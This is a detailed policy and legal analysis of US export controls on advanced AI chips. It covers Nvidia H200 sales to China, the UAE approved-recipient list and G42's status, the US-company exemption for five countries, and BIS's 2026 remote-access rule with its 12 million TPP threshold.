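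On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that his description covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

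Exports then grew. In November, Reuters cited sources saying that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Chinese officials had not approved large-scale imports. One source said several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in recent months. The Information had reported in July that Chinese officials might allow fewer than 200,000 in total.

Nvidia's accounts suggest that it had completed far fewer sales than the Hong Kong figure implies. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ended October 25. Hopper includes the H200, but Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not report H200 sales separately. At $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Earlier quarters cannot explain much of the gap, since exports were minimal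 in mid-July. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stored chips as sales, or the anonymous sources' number is too high.

On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Kress, by then interim chief executive, gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The company was under scrutiny over its China business, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, though he soon returned. The licensing rule did not change, so BIS may still approve sales, but Nvidia's decision and the Chinese import limits now hold them back.

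### The GAIN AI Act

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip companies to offer their products to US firms before selling them to China. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the act in October 2025. Congress then removed it from the annual defense bill after Nvidia and the White House opposed it.

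The January rule adopted a milder version of the idea, which requires the exporter to certify that the sale will not delay any American order. A law would have been harder to weaken, because BIS can change its own conditions without Congress's approval.

The GAIN AI Act is not law, and Banks now backs a different bill. Eastland reported on December 4, 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to this year's defense bill, which still had to pass (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. An earlier version would also have let Congress block individual licenses (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The H200 is a generation older than Blackwell, so licensed sales of it could apparently continue.

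Nvidia's public position has moved closer to Banks's. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. When Banks reminded him that he had called the GAIN AI Act "detrimental" a year earlier, Huang replied that he did not recall saying so.

### Should the United States allow these sales?

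Supporters of the sales argue that a Chinese company that builds on Nvidia's chips also depends on Nvidia's software, and that every H200 it buys is a sale Huawei loses. According to Tom's Hardware, American officials concluded that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips could slow China's progress toward making its own. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls that he voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and that foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

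The precedent is good, but the Huawei figures support it less well. For almost all of that half-year, BIS was willing to consider licenses for the H200, while Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying it. Allowing sales could not win back customers whose government wanted them to buy from Huawei.

Opponents argue that China's main shortage is computing power and that these sales would relieve it. *Regulations and implications* estimates that Huawei will not have a chip close to the H200 until late 2027. It also cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that Huawei's 2026 output would equal 390,000 H200s. By that estimate, selling China 700,000 to 900,000 H200s would roughly triple the supply.

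That may overstate the effect. *Regulations and implications* puts Huawei's best available chip at 60% of the H100's performance. If all 572,000 chips that Huawei shipped in six months performed that well, they would equal about 343,000 H200s. At that rate, the American chips would still slightly more than double the year's supply. Chinese buyers clearly want them. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

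Chinese officials' reported plans for the H200 support the opponents' argument. The Information reported in July that companies could buy the chips to train models but should give priority to Chinese processors for running them. Under such a policy, Huawei would keep a growing market at home, while Chinese developers would get American chips for the work that Huawei's chips do less well. The supporters' argument depends on the H200 replacing Chinese chips, but the 50% cap cannot make that happen because the Chinese government decides which companies may import it and for what purposes.

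## Approved recipients and exemptions for US companies

For sales to China, BIS attaches its conditions to individual licenses. For several other countries, it now generally requires a license for advanced AI chips but exempts recipients it trusts. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), it has listed those recipients by name since July 2026. In Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, it has based the exemption on a company's nationality since November 2026, so a company headquartered in the United States needs no license there as long as the seller reports the sale. The exemption for these five countries is part of an interim rule that BIS may still change.

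### From licenses to a list

In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. It did not detail the attached security and reporting requirements, so outsiders cannot compare them with the standards for validated end users (VEUs).

If all the chips were B200s, each company's 35,000 would have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 1.26 billion. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed a National VEU 1.58 billion in one country by the end of 2025. The administration had condemned that rule as overreaching, but the rule's cap was higher than what these approvals gave each company.

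A license covers a fixed quantity, so a supplier would have had to apply again to sell G42 more than 35,000 chips. BIS could then have checked how G42 was using the first batch before approving more. BIS gave up that check in July 2026, when it put G42 on the UAE list with no limit on quantity. Humain still needs licenses because Saudi Arabia is in Country Group D:4, but according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS reviews applications for that group with a presumption of approval.

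Because of the list, export law may also no longer hold G42 to the promises it made in 2025, unless it made the same promises in another agreement. Section 750.7(i) of the EAR generally releases foreign buyers from license conditions once they could receive the same items without a license.

### Who may receive chips in the UAE

The list is in supplement no. 8 to part 740 of the EAR, which BIS published in the Federal Register with the July rule.

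| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips without a license | Other sensitive items under a license exception |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes |
| G42, including G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 | Yes, until April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise | No |

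The last column refers to License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers certain military goods, satellites and industrial technology for trusted destinations. BIS expects the American companies to use it for data center equipment such as thermal imaging cameras. G42 and Core42 can't use the exception, so they have to get such equipment another way.

The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations, contractors or organizations that receive government grants. The defense ministry can buy chips without a license, but a state-owned oil company needs one.

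A US headquarters does not exempt a company from the license requirement in the UAE either. Anthropic, for example, is headquartered in San Francisco but is not on the list, so its suppliers would need a license to ship chips to a data center it ran in Dubai. The eight listed companies can use any of their subsidiaries, but G42's entry names only G42 Cloud Technology and has no general clause for its other subsidiaries.

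A shipment can go without a license only if the ultimate consignee and every end user are on the list. The ultimate consignee is the main party abroad that receives the goods, and an end user is a party that receives and ultimately uses them. If Oracle installs servers in its own Abu Dhabi data center, its subsidiary there is both, and the seller needs no license. If Oracle plans to hand half of the servers to an unlisted Emirati partner to run, the partner is also an end user, and the seller needs a license. A leasing company that only pays for the servers does not have to be on the list.

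Cloud customers are harder to classify. An Emirati bank that rents computing time from Oracle never receives a chip, so it is not an end user in the ordinary sense and can stay off the list. But BIS has recently used the term more broadly in a different part of the rules, aimed at companies from the restricted countries. Holland & Knight report that BIS describes a customer that takes more than half of a data center's computing power there as a "remote end user". An unlisted company that wants to rent a whole data center in Abu Dhabi would be wise to ask BIS first whether it counts as an end user.

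BIS estimated that the July rule would save only about 50 license applications a year, worth $950 in staff time, including applications for many goods other than chips. The listed companies gain more from being able to plan. G42 can order 100,000 chips without wondering whether BIS will approve them, at least until April 2027.

### "Become U.S. companies"

In its introduction to the July rule, BIS wrote that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, they will have to apply to stay on the list. The deadline falls 270 days after the rule took effect. BIS did not define a US company, and the phrase could mean at least three things with very different costs.

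The easiest way for a foreign company to become a US company is to incorporate in the United States. G42 could set up a Delaware corporation, put its business under it and carry on in Abu Dhabi with the same owners and managers. The new corporation would be a "U.S. person" under the EAR, which limit what US persons may do anywhere in the world to support weapons programs and foreign military intelligence. BIS would gain some legal authority over the company's conduct as well as its chips, but the Emirati owners would still control it.

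BIS may instead have meant that G42 must move its headquarters, since it calls the eight American companies on the list "U.S.-headquartered". G42 would then have to run its business from the United States, and regulators would have to decide how many executives and how much decision-making it must move there before its headquarters counted as American.

Requiring American ownership would be the most demanding interpretation. It would most directly address any concern about Emirati state influence, but the current owners would have to sell control of a company central to their country's AI plans.

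If G42 moved its headquarters to the United States, it would apparently also qualify for the exemption in the five countries and could receive chips in Malaysia or Brazil without a license. The exemption has no expiry date.

The binding text does not mention becoming a US company. Under a note to the list, both authorizations expire automatically on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS could therefore extend G42's authorization or let it expire, whether G42 reincorporated in Delaware or stayed entirely Emirati.

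If G42 lost its status as an approved recipient, it could keep the chips it had, and its suppliers could apply for licenses. BIS reviews license applications for the UAE with a presumption of approval, but it could again set quantities and conditions for each purchase.

BIS did not list MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investment company, as an approved recipient, but wrote that it "intends to favorably review" applications to export semiconductors and servers to the UAE that involve MGX. Since the UAE already has a presumption of approval, the promise may add little beyond political reassurance. It appears only in the introduction to the rule, so MGX would have trouble relying on it if BIS changed its mind.

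### Five more countries

BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries to which AI chip exports require a license because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that four of the five countries (Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand) were regularly cited among the ten largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies, while demand in China was falling. Scrutiny has also focused on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centers in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years and denies diverting any to China, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

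However, large imports are weak evidence of smuggling. Chinese companies had been renting computing power in these countries, which uses the chips without moving them. American companies were also buying, and the Taipei Times (2025) reported that Oracle and others were massively expanding their data centers in Malaysia. None of this explains the case of Brazil, which was not among the importers that drew attention.

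The countries also differ. According to Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*, Malaysia began requiring a permit in July 2025 for the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance American AI chips. Singapore already had strong export controls, while Thailand was more exposed, with reports linking a Bangkok firm to alleged diversion. The license requirement applies equally to all five countries, although BIS reviews applications case by case and considers how effective each country's controls are and how well its government works with BIS.

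Most license exceptions are unavailable for these sales. The old terms still applied to goods already in transit when the rule came out, as long as they arrived within 30 days.

BIS can add countries quickly. The commerce secretary may designate another country after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman. Adding a single company to the UAE list requires consulting both. BIS also does not have to ask for public comment first, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts its export rules from the usual procedure. The Information reported before the rule came out that Norway and South Africa might be covered, so a data center investor in an unlisted country cannot assume that the country will stay off the list.

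The Commerce Department plans to monitor governments that tolerate evasion and to consider measures beyond a license requirement, including restrictions on their exports to the United States, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.

### The exemption and the monthly reports

A sale to the five countries needs no license if the ultimate consignee or end user is headquartered in the United States, or has an ultimate parent there, and the seller files its reports. American companies do not have to apply for the exemption or appear on a list, and their size and age do not matter.

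The wording for the five countries is looser than for the UAE, where the consignee and all end users must be approved. Katten and other law firms describe the five-country test as consignee *or* end user. Read literally, that test exempts a sale of servers delivered to a Malaysian company for Google's use, because the end user is American. It might also exempt a sale to an American consignee with a Malaysian end user, which would undo much of the license requirement. A cautious seller would apply for a license whenever a non-American company was going to run the machines.

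A foreign group's US subsidiary might also qualify, because either the company's own headquarters or its parent's can make it eligible. For example, a subsidiary truly headquartered in Texas could apparently receive chips in Thailand even if its parent was in France. The headquarters test would still prevent a Chinese group from doing the same.

The seller sends BIS its report by the first business day of the month after the transaction. For servers shipped on Friday, January 29, 2027, it would have one business day, because the report would be due on Monday, February 1. Each report must include the following, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026):

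- the parties and their ultimate parents;
- the final destination and any additional end users;
- the product's name, stock number and export classification;
- its TPP, the quantity and the date.

BIS can add up these reports to see how much computing power each American company is installing in each country. The reports cover only the sale, so BIS can't use them to track who rents the chips afterwards. If an American company later sells its used servers to a local firm, the sale is an in-country transfer and needs a license unless the new recipient also qualifies.

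BIS has posted filing instructions on its website and warned that they may change (BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*).

### Three companies order 10,000 chips

Suppose three companies each want 10,000 B200s, with a combined TPP of 360 million per order.

If an American cloud company plans to install chips in Johor, Malaysia, a server dealer in Taiwan can ship them to the company's Malaysian subsidiary without a license. Reexporting the chips to Malaysia would normally require one, but the subsidiary's ultimate parent is American, so the shipment is exempt. The dealer reports the sale the next month. The exemption has no equivalent of the Diffusion Rule's 7% limit, so the company could order 100,000 chips on the same terms.

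When a nearby Malaysian operator places the same order, the dealer has to apply for a license. BIS considers the risk to national security, as well as Malaysia's export controls and cooperation, which the operator can't influence. Even with an excellent record, the operator doesn't know when it will get its chips or how many. Its bank may want to see the license before financing the building.

The operator can instead build the data center and lease the space to an American company that brings its own chips, since the exemption depends on who receives the chips, regardless of who owns the building. The operator would earn rent and avoid the license, but the American company would have the cloud customers.

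If an Emirati company that is not on the list wants chips in Dubai, its supplier can apply for a license with a presumption of approval, which in principle leaves the company better off than the Malaysian operator. The company can also ask BIS to add it to the list. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, and BIS must notify the company within another five. If the company is added, it can receive this order and later ones without a license, to the extent its entry allows.

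An Emirati company on the approved-recipient list would still need a license to install chips in Johor, Malaysia, because the list covers only recipients in the UAE. G42 would also need a license, unless it had become a US company by then.

### How this differs from validated end-user status

The newer arrangements ask much less of their beneficiaries than VEU status did, at least in the published rules.

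| | Data center VEU, 2024 terms | UAE list | US-company exemption in the five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | No longer available | In force | In force as an interim rule |
| Who decides | Committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and other agencies | Commerce secretary, after consulting the secretary of state and national security adviser | Nobody; the company qualifies by nationality |
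| Published criteria | Compliance record, protection against diversion, business ties, openness to inspection and others | National security and foreign policy interests, including compliance record and abilities | US headquarters or ultimate parent |
| Security duties | Detailed security and supplier plans, plus inspections | None in the list itself | None in the exemption |
| Reports | Twice a year on chips, customers and use | None specific to AI chips | Monthly on sales, by the seller |

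The loss of security standards is the biggest change. A VEU must keep Chinese equipment out of its data center and explain to BIS how it controls access to its machines, but an American company in Johor can use the exemption without doing either. Large cloud companies have their own reasons to protect their machines, but a smaller American company may not have the same staff or habits. G42 may have security duties under the agreement between the two governments or under terms BIS has not published.

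BIS can check some things without formal reports because it has an export control officer in the UAE and works with the authorities there. But 30 days is not long to examine a company that wants to join the list, especially if BIS wants to visit a data center, talk to customers and trace the company's owners. VEU applicants had to provide much of that information when they applied.

Supplement no. 8 provides no appeal procedure for a company that BIS keeps off the UAE list. The company can apply again or, like a failed VEU applicant, rely on ordinary licenses. BIS could revoke VEU status at any time, while G42's authorization has a known expiration date.

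A Malaysian operator has lost more in the change. If Malaysia had required a license in 2024, the operator could have tried to earn standing permission under the VEU program by meeting BIS's terms. In the five countries, it now has no equivalent path. It can still get licenses for individual orders, but no record of compliance will qualify it for an exemption limited to US companies.

### Is the exemption fair to other companies?

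The rule gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in some of the fastest-growing data center markets. A hospital group in Kuala Lumpur that needs computing power by summer, for example, will prefer a supplier that can promise a date. An American supplier can order chips as soon as it signs the contract, but a Malaysian supplier's date depends on BIS approving its application. Even if BIS approves every application, the Malaysian company could lose the sale because of the delay.

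BIS requires the license to prevent diversion, and the exemption partly fits that purpose. An American parent has assets and executives within reach of American courts, so if its Malaysian subsidiary sent chips to China, the parent could face penalties at home and lose far more than the shipment was worth. A small reseller in Singapore might close before investigators arrived. American companies also remain subject to separate limits on how much computing power they may supply to Chinese customers.

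But those arguments apply in part to companies from allied countries. A Japanese cloud company, for example, also has a reputation to lose and a government with strong export controls. Under the Diffusion Rule, it could have sought Universal VEU status and built in most of the world. In Johor today, its supplier has to apply for a license, just as it would for an unknown local reseller, while an American competitor is exempt. BIS may well treat the Japanese company's case differently from the reseller's.

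A company's nationality is also a poor guide to how careful it is about its customers. According to The Tech Portal, The Information had reported that the exemption would cover American-run data centers that blocked users in embargoed countries, which would have tied the exemption to the company's conduct. In the final version, BIS made the exemption depend on headquarters and reports, and dealt with restricted users through a separate worldwide control.

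BIS could reduce the unfairness and keep the license requirement by exempting any company, wherever it is based, that met published security terms, opened its records to inspectors and had its suppliers file the monthly reports. American companies would then have to meet the same terms, which would also make their chips in Johor safer.

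## Controls on remote access to computing power

Until recently, an American company with chips installed in Malaysia under the nationality exemption could usually rent them to a customer in Shanghai without asking BIS. The remote-access rule, now in force through section 744.24 of the EAR, restricts large arrangements of this kind.

### Why renting was not exporting

The EAR control the movement of items, and a rented server does not move. BIS advised in January 2009 that renting out computing capacity falls outside the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes the reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS took a similar view of software that foreigners used on an American server but could not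 download.

BIS wrote that advice more than a decade before it controlled AI chips. Once the controls took effect in October 2022, the advice meant that a Chinese company could rent a chip it was not allowed to buy. Some did so early on. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company, got access to Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud providers and other third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a "path of least resistance" around the controls on physical chips. Renting was easier than smuggling, so a company that could lawfully rent computing power in Malaysia had little reason to risk diverting chips to China.

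Renting computing power has drawbacks for the customer. The provider can cut off access, and may be able to see how much computing power the customer is using and for how long. But a company training an AI model needs the finished model, and has no particular need to own the chips.

### The training statement and the Remote Access Security Act

BIS first addressed the gap in its May 13, 2025 policy statement on training AI models. The statement covered only models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so a Malaysian data center could still train a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer. If the retailer actually intended the model for missile design, the chip supplier would have broken the law only if it had knowledge of that purpose, which the retailer would be unlikely to disclose.

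BIS also advised sellers to look more closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, according to the National Law Review. At the power-to-chip ratio that Just Security used for G42, 10 megawatts would power about 3,500 Blackwell chips. If they were B200s, their combined total processing performance (TPP) would be about 126 million, more than ten times the threshold BIS later chose for remote access. The end-use controls underlying the May 2025 statement remain in force.

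A broader proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives on January 12, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the act would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or cloud services. BIS could require a license for the access itself, even without a shipment. Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons sponsor the Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

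The act had some support from both parties but had not become law as of November 18, 2026, according to WilmerHale. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the remote-access rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. It is unusual for an agency to say this about its own regulation, and WilmerHale takes the statement as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

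### What triggers a license

Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers the chips needs a license if they have "knowledge" that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP "to or for" companies that count as belonging to the restricted countries under the headquarters test. BIS still doesn't require a license for the rental contract itself.

The control covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip, when sold separately.

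BIS presumes a seller has this knowledge if the data center will not explain how it checks its own customers. BIS can also tell a company directly that a particular sale needs a license, which removes any argument about what the company knew.

The data center can be in any foreign country, including a close ally, and BIS made no exception for American operators. A US cloud company in Johor may receive chips without a license under the exemption for the five countries but still need one under section 744.24 because it plans to serve a large Chinese customer.

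The National Law Review concludes that the new control does not cover computing power rented from data centers in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Beijing company that needs a licensed supplier to rent 10,000 B200s in Japan could rent the same number in Ohio without triggering section 744.24. BIS may have been less worried about US data centers because American officials can easily investigate them, and it is hard to see how an export rule could have covered them. The Remote Access Security Act might cover them, since the Institute for Security and Technology describes it as applying to some foreign access to computing power hosted in the United States.

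The National Law Review converted the threshold into hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP of each | Number needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

The threshold applies only to the part of a data center that serves companies from the restricted countries. An operator with 50,000 H100s can therefore rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without reaching it.

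It is less clear whether to add several customers' computing power together. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 100 H100s from one data center, they would use about 15.8 million TPP in total, but none would come close to the 12 million threshold alone. Katten describes the threshold as applying to computing power for "a" company from a restricted country, while WilmerHale refers to the access that "companies" within the rule receive. A careful operator would add together the computing power used by all ten.

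The threshold also measures computing capacity, regardless of how long a customer rents it. TPP is a rate, so a company that rents 800 H100s for a weekend is above the threshold, while one that rents 700 for three years is below it.

No license exception is available. BIS reviews applications case by case, with no presumption for or against approval.

### Two sites and one Chinese customer

BIS counts "linked data centers" together to prevent an operator from staying under the 12 million TPP threshold by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. Linked data centers are separate sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". A digital link between the sites is enough.

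Suppose, for example, that a company from Hangzhou rents 400 H100s at each of an operator's two sites, in Oslo and Bergen. That comes to about 6.3 million TPP per site and 12.7 million in total. If the operator runs the sites as one system, moving the customer's work to whichever has free chips, the combined total counts toward the threshold and suppliers need a license to send new chips for this service. To avoid this requirement, the operator could cut the customer back to 757 chips in total, or separate the sites so that they no longer share work, which would put each well below the threshold.

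The chips that train a large model exchange data constantly, so two groups of 400 that cannot work together are much less useful for training than one group of 800. Running a finished model is easier to divide because each user's question can go to a different site. The linked-site test should therefore limit training more than it limits running chatbots.

Large cloud companies have a harder problem than this two-site operator. Their services let customers move work between regions and keep copies of data in several places, which is close to BIS's description of a link. Under a broad reading of that description, a cloud company might have to add up its Chinese customers' computing power across much of the world. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves companies from the restricted countries. It also lists the threshold and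 the method of adding up sites as issues to raise in public comments.

The customer could also connect the sites itself. If the Hangzhou company rented 400 H100s from each of two unrelated operators and wrote its own software to divide the work, the operators might not know about each other. BIS could argue that the customer had linked the sites, but a license requirement based on knowledge would be hard to apply to an operator that saw only its own half of the work.

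### A Dutch tenant with a Chinese client

The words "to or for" extend the control beyond the company that signs the rental contract. In its introduction to the rule, BIS included cases where a data center's customer is from outside the restricted countries but trains AI models for a company inside them, takes part in such training, or provides models to such a company. Holland & Knight quotes the passage and points out that it increases the checks a seller must make.

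Suppose a Dutch engineering firm with Dutch owners and staff rents 1,000 H100s, about 15.8 million TPP, in a Finnish data center. A manufacturer in Shenzhen pays the firm to train a model that finds defects in circuit boards, and the manufacturer never logs in. If a supplier knows about the contract when it ships chips to Finland for this work, it needs a license. Under the May 2025 statement, the supplier would not have needed one, because the model has no connection with weapons or military intelligence.

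The case is harder if the firm uses only 300 of its chips for the Shenzhen contract. Those 300 provide about 4.7 million TPP. It would make sense to count only them, because the other 700 do no work for the Chinese client. But the firm might shift chips between projects from week to week, and the data center would have to trust the firm's account of which chips it used for which project.

A bigger question is what counts as "providing" a model. If a French developer trains a chatbot on 5,000 B200s and later sells a copy to a bank in Beijing, the developer has provided a model to a Chinese company. If all 5,000 chips counted, the control would cover an ordinary software sale, even though the developer built the chatbot for customers everywhere. The problem would be greater for an open model, which anyone can download. BIS may not intend that result, and it would solve most of the problem by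 stating clearly that the control covers only models made to order.

### Changes after delivery

A data center can take on Chinese customers long after its chips arrive. BIS treats a change from a permitted use of the chips to a restricted one as an in-country transfer.

For example, an operator in Iceland might buy 5,000 H100s for European customers and then, in January 2027, agree to rent 800 of them to a Beijing company. In BIS's view, the agreement changes the use of those 800 chips even though they stay in place, and the operator must get a license before the service begins. This applies even if the operator bought the servers secondhand and had no part in the original export.

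To make sure operators hear about this, BIS requires suppliers to warn the recipient when they ship chips without a license. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) places the duty in section 744.24(e). The warning costs almost nothing to send, and an operator that has received it will struggle to claim later that it did not know the law.

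In section 744.24, BIS also restricted use of the EAR's *de minimis* provisions, which can leave a foreign-made product outside US jurisdiction if it contains only a small proportion of controlled American content. For example, a German manufacturer of a supercomputer containing American chips cannot use these provisions if it knows, at any point in the chain of development, production or use, that the machine will serve a restricted purpose.

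Data centers that were already serving companies from the restricted countries above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from the rule's effective date, to obtain a license if they want to continue. BIS warned that those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions".

That wording suggests a legal difficulty. If a data center in Iceland has rented the same 2,000 chips to the same Chinese customer since 2025, neither the chips' location nor their use has changed, so there is no obvious export or transfer to license. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition such a license would overcome. In practice, BIS may not need a strong legal basis, because a data center that expects to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips has good reason to comply even if its lawyers question the deadline.

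### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempted computing power that a data center provides exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", the software that decides which products or videos a user sees next. It reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The system must be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest content, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS.

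A Chinese video company could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Singapore to recommend clips to its users without a license under section 744.24, though the five-country requirement might still apply to shipping the chips there. If the company also used the chips to train a chatbot, it would lose the exemption, because they would no longer serve only a recommender system.

The exemption protects a large and mostly harmless business, and without it BIS would probably have faced many license applications for work such as ranking products and videos. But the same H100 can do exempt or controlled work, and an inspector looking at the racks cannot tell which it is doing. The data center's operator may not know either if the customer encrypts its work. BIS will have to rely on the reports, on usage records, and perhaps on patterns of network traffic and electricity use.

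It is also unclear whether the exemption covers recommenders that use generative models, which produce text or images. WilmerHale describes the exemption as excluding systems designed or used to generate new content, while Legal 500 writes that it excludes any system "incorporating generative models." Under the stricter reading, a shopping site would lose the exemption if it used a language model to process product reviews before ranking the products, even if customers never saw any text the model wrote.

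### Did an older rule already cover this?

Alongside the new control, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made a claim about an older one, the headquarters test from its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Section 744.23(a)(3) covers chips sent anywhere "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. Most people understood this to mean a Chinese company receiving chips at its own foreign data center.

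BIS now reads the requirement more broadly. In the introduction to the remote-access rule, it wrote that the requirement "is not, and has never been" limited to chips going to such a company as recipient or end user. Under BIS's reading, it also covers chips that the company buys directly or indirectly, and data centers where the company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning it takes more than half of the total computing power. BIS told companies that had violated the requirement to report themselves.

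The two controls can give different answers for the same Chinese customer:

| Data center | Rented to a Chinese company | New control, section 744.24 | Older control, as BIS reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 H100s | 400 | No, about 6.3 million TPP | Yes, 67% |
| 10,000 H100s | 700 | No, about 11.1 million TPP | No, 7% |
| 10,000 H100s | 1,000 | Yes, about 15.8 million TPP | No, 10% |
| 10,000 H100s | 6,000 | Yes, about 95 million TPP | Yes, 60% |

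The older control apparently has no minimum amount of computing power, so it can cover a small data center that the new one does not. Applications under it may also face a tougher review. BIS decides applications under section 744.24 case by case, but it has generally presumed it would refuse chips for Chinese companies abroad.

BIS can reasonably argue that chips are "for" a Chinese company if an operator in Malaysia builds a data center to that company's specifications and rents it the whole building for ten years. An exporter that knew these facts and still relied on the chips not being delivered to China was taking a risk.

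But this reading conflicts with much of what BIS had told companies, including its advice of 2009 and 2014. It would also have been strange for BIS to limit its May 2025 statement so narrowly if supplying a data center mainly used by a Chinese company already required a license. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, whose sponsors thought BIS needed new powers. The 50% threshold comes from the introduction that BIS wrote in 2026, so an exporter in 2024 could not have known about it.

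Lawyers have therefore been skeptical of BIS's statements about past data centers, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable". The National Law Review treats the statements as a retroactive ban and mocks the idea that the prohibition had existed since 2023 without anyone noticing. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney is slightly more open to BIS's reading, writing that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access.

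BIS would do better to enforce its interpretation only from November 2026, except against exporters that arranged purchases for Chinese companies through a front. Its May 2026 guidance had let bona fide data centers carry on for the time being. It would be hard to penalize an exporter for failing in 2024 to see a violation that BIS did not spell out until two and a half years later.

### BIS's legal authority

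The new control has a firmer legal basis than BIS's reading of the old one, but some parts of it are less secure than others. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, reexports and transfers of items. WilmerHale argues that BIS appears to be stretching this power to cover a service, the supply of computing capacity by non-American companies, and that it is unclear whether the statute supports every part of the rule.

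The requirement for new shipments is the easiest part to defend. When Nvidia or a server dealer sends chips to Finland, a controlled item crosses a border, and BIS has long required licenses based on the buyer's intended use, even for items that would not otherwise need one. BIS calls the control a "logical extension" of the existing license requirement for Chinese companies abroad, which seems fair for shipments.

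Calling a new rental contract a transfer is harder to justify. The EAR recognize changes of use, but a server does the same work in the same place when it switches from one customer's data to another's. The 90-day deadline for existing services is even harder to justify, because it applies even where the customer has stayed the same. If BIS loses in court on either point, it could still refuse licenses for new chips to data centers that serve Chinese companies. It would have less power over chips already installed, and the Remote Access Security Act would help it most there.

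### Is the threshold too low?

WilmerHale calls the threshold of 12 million TPP "notably low". A single customer can exceed it with four racks of Nvidia's B300s, and will need fewer racks as chips improve unless BIS raises the threshold.

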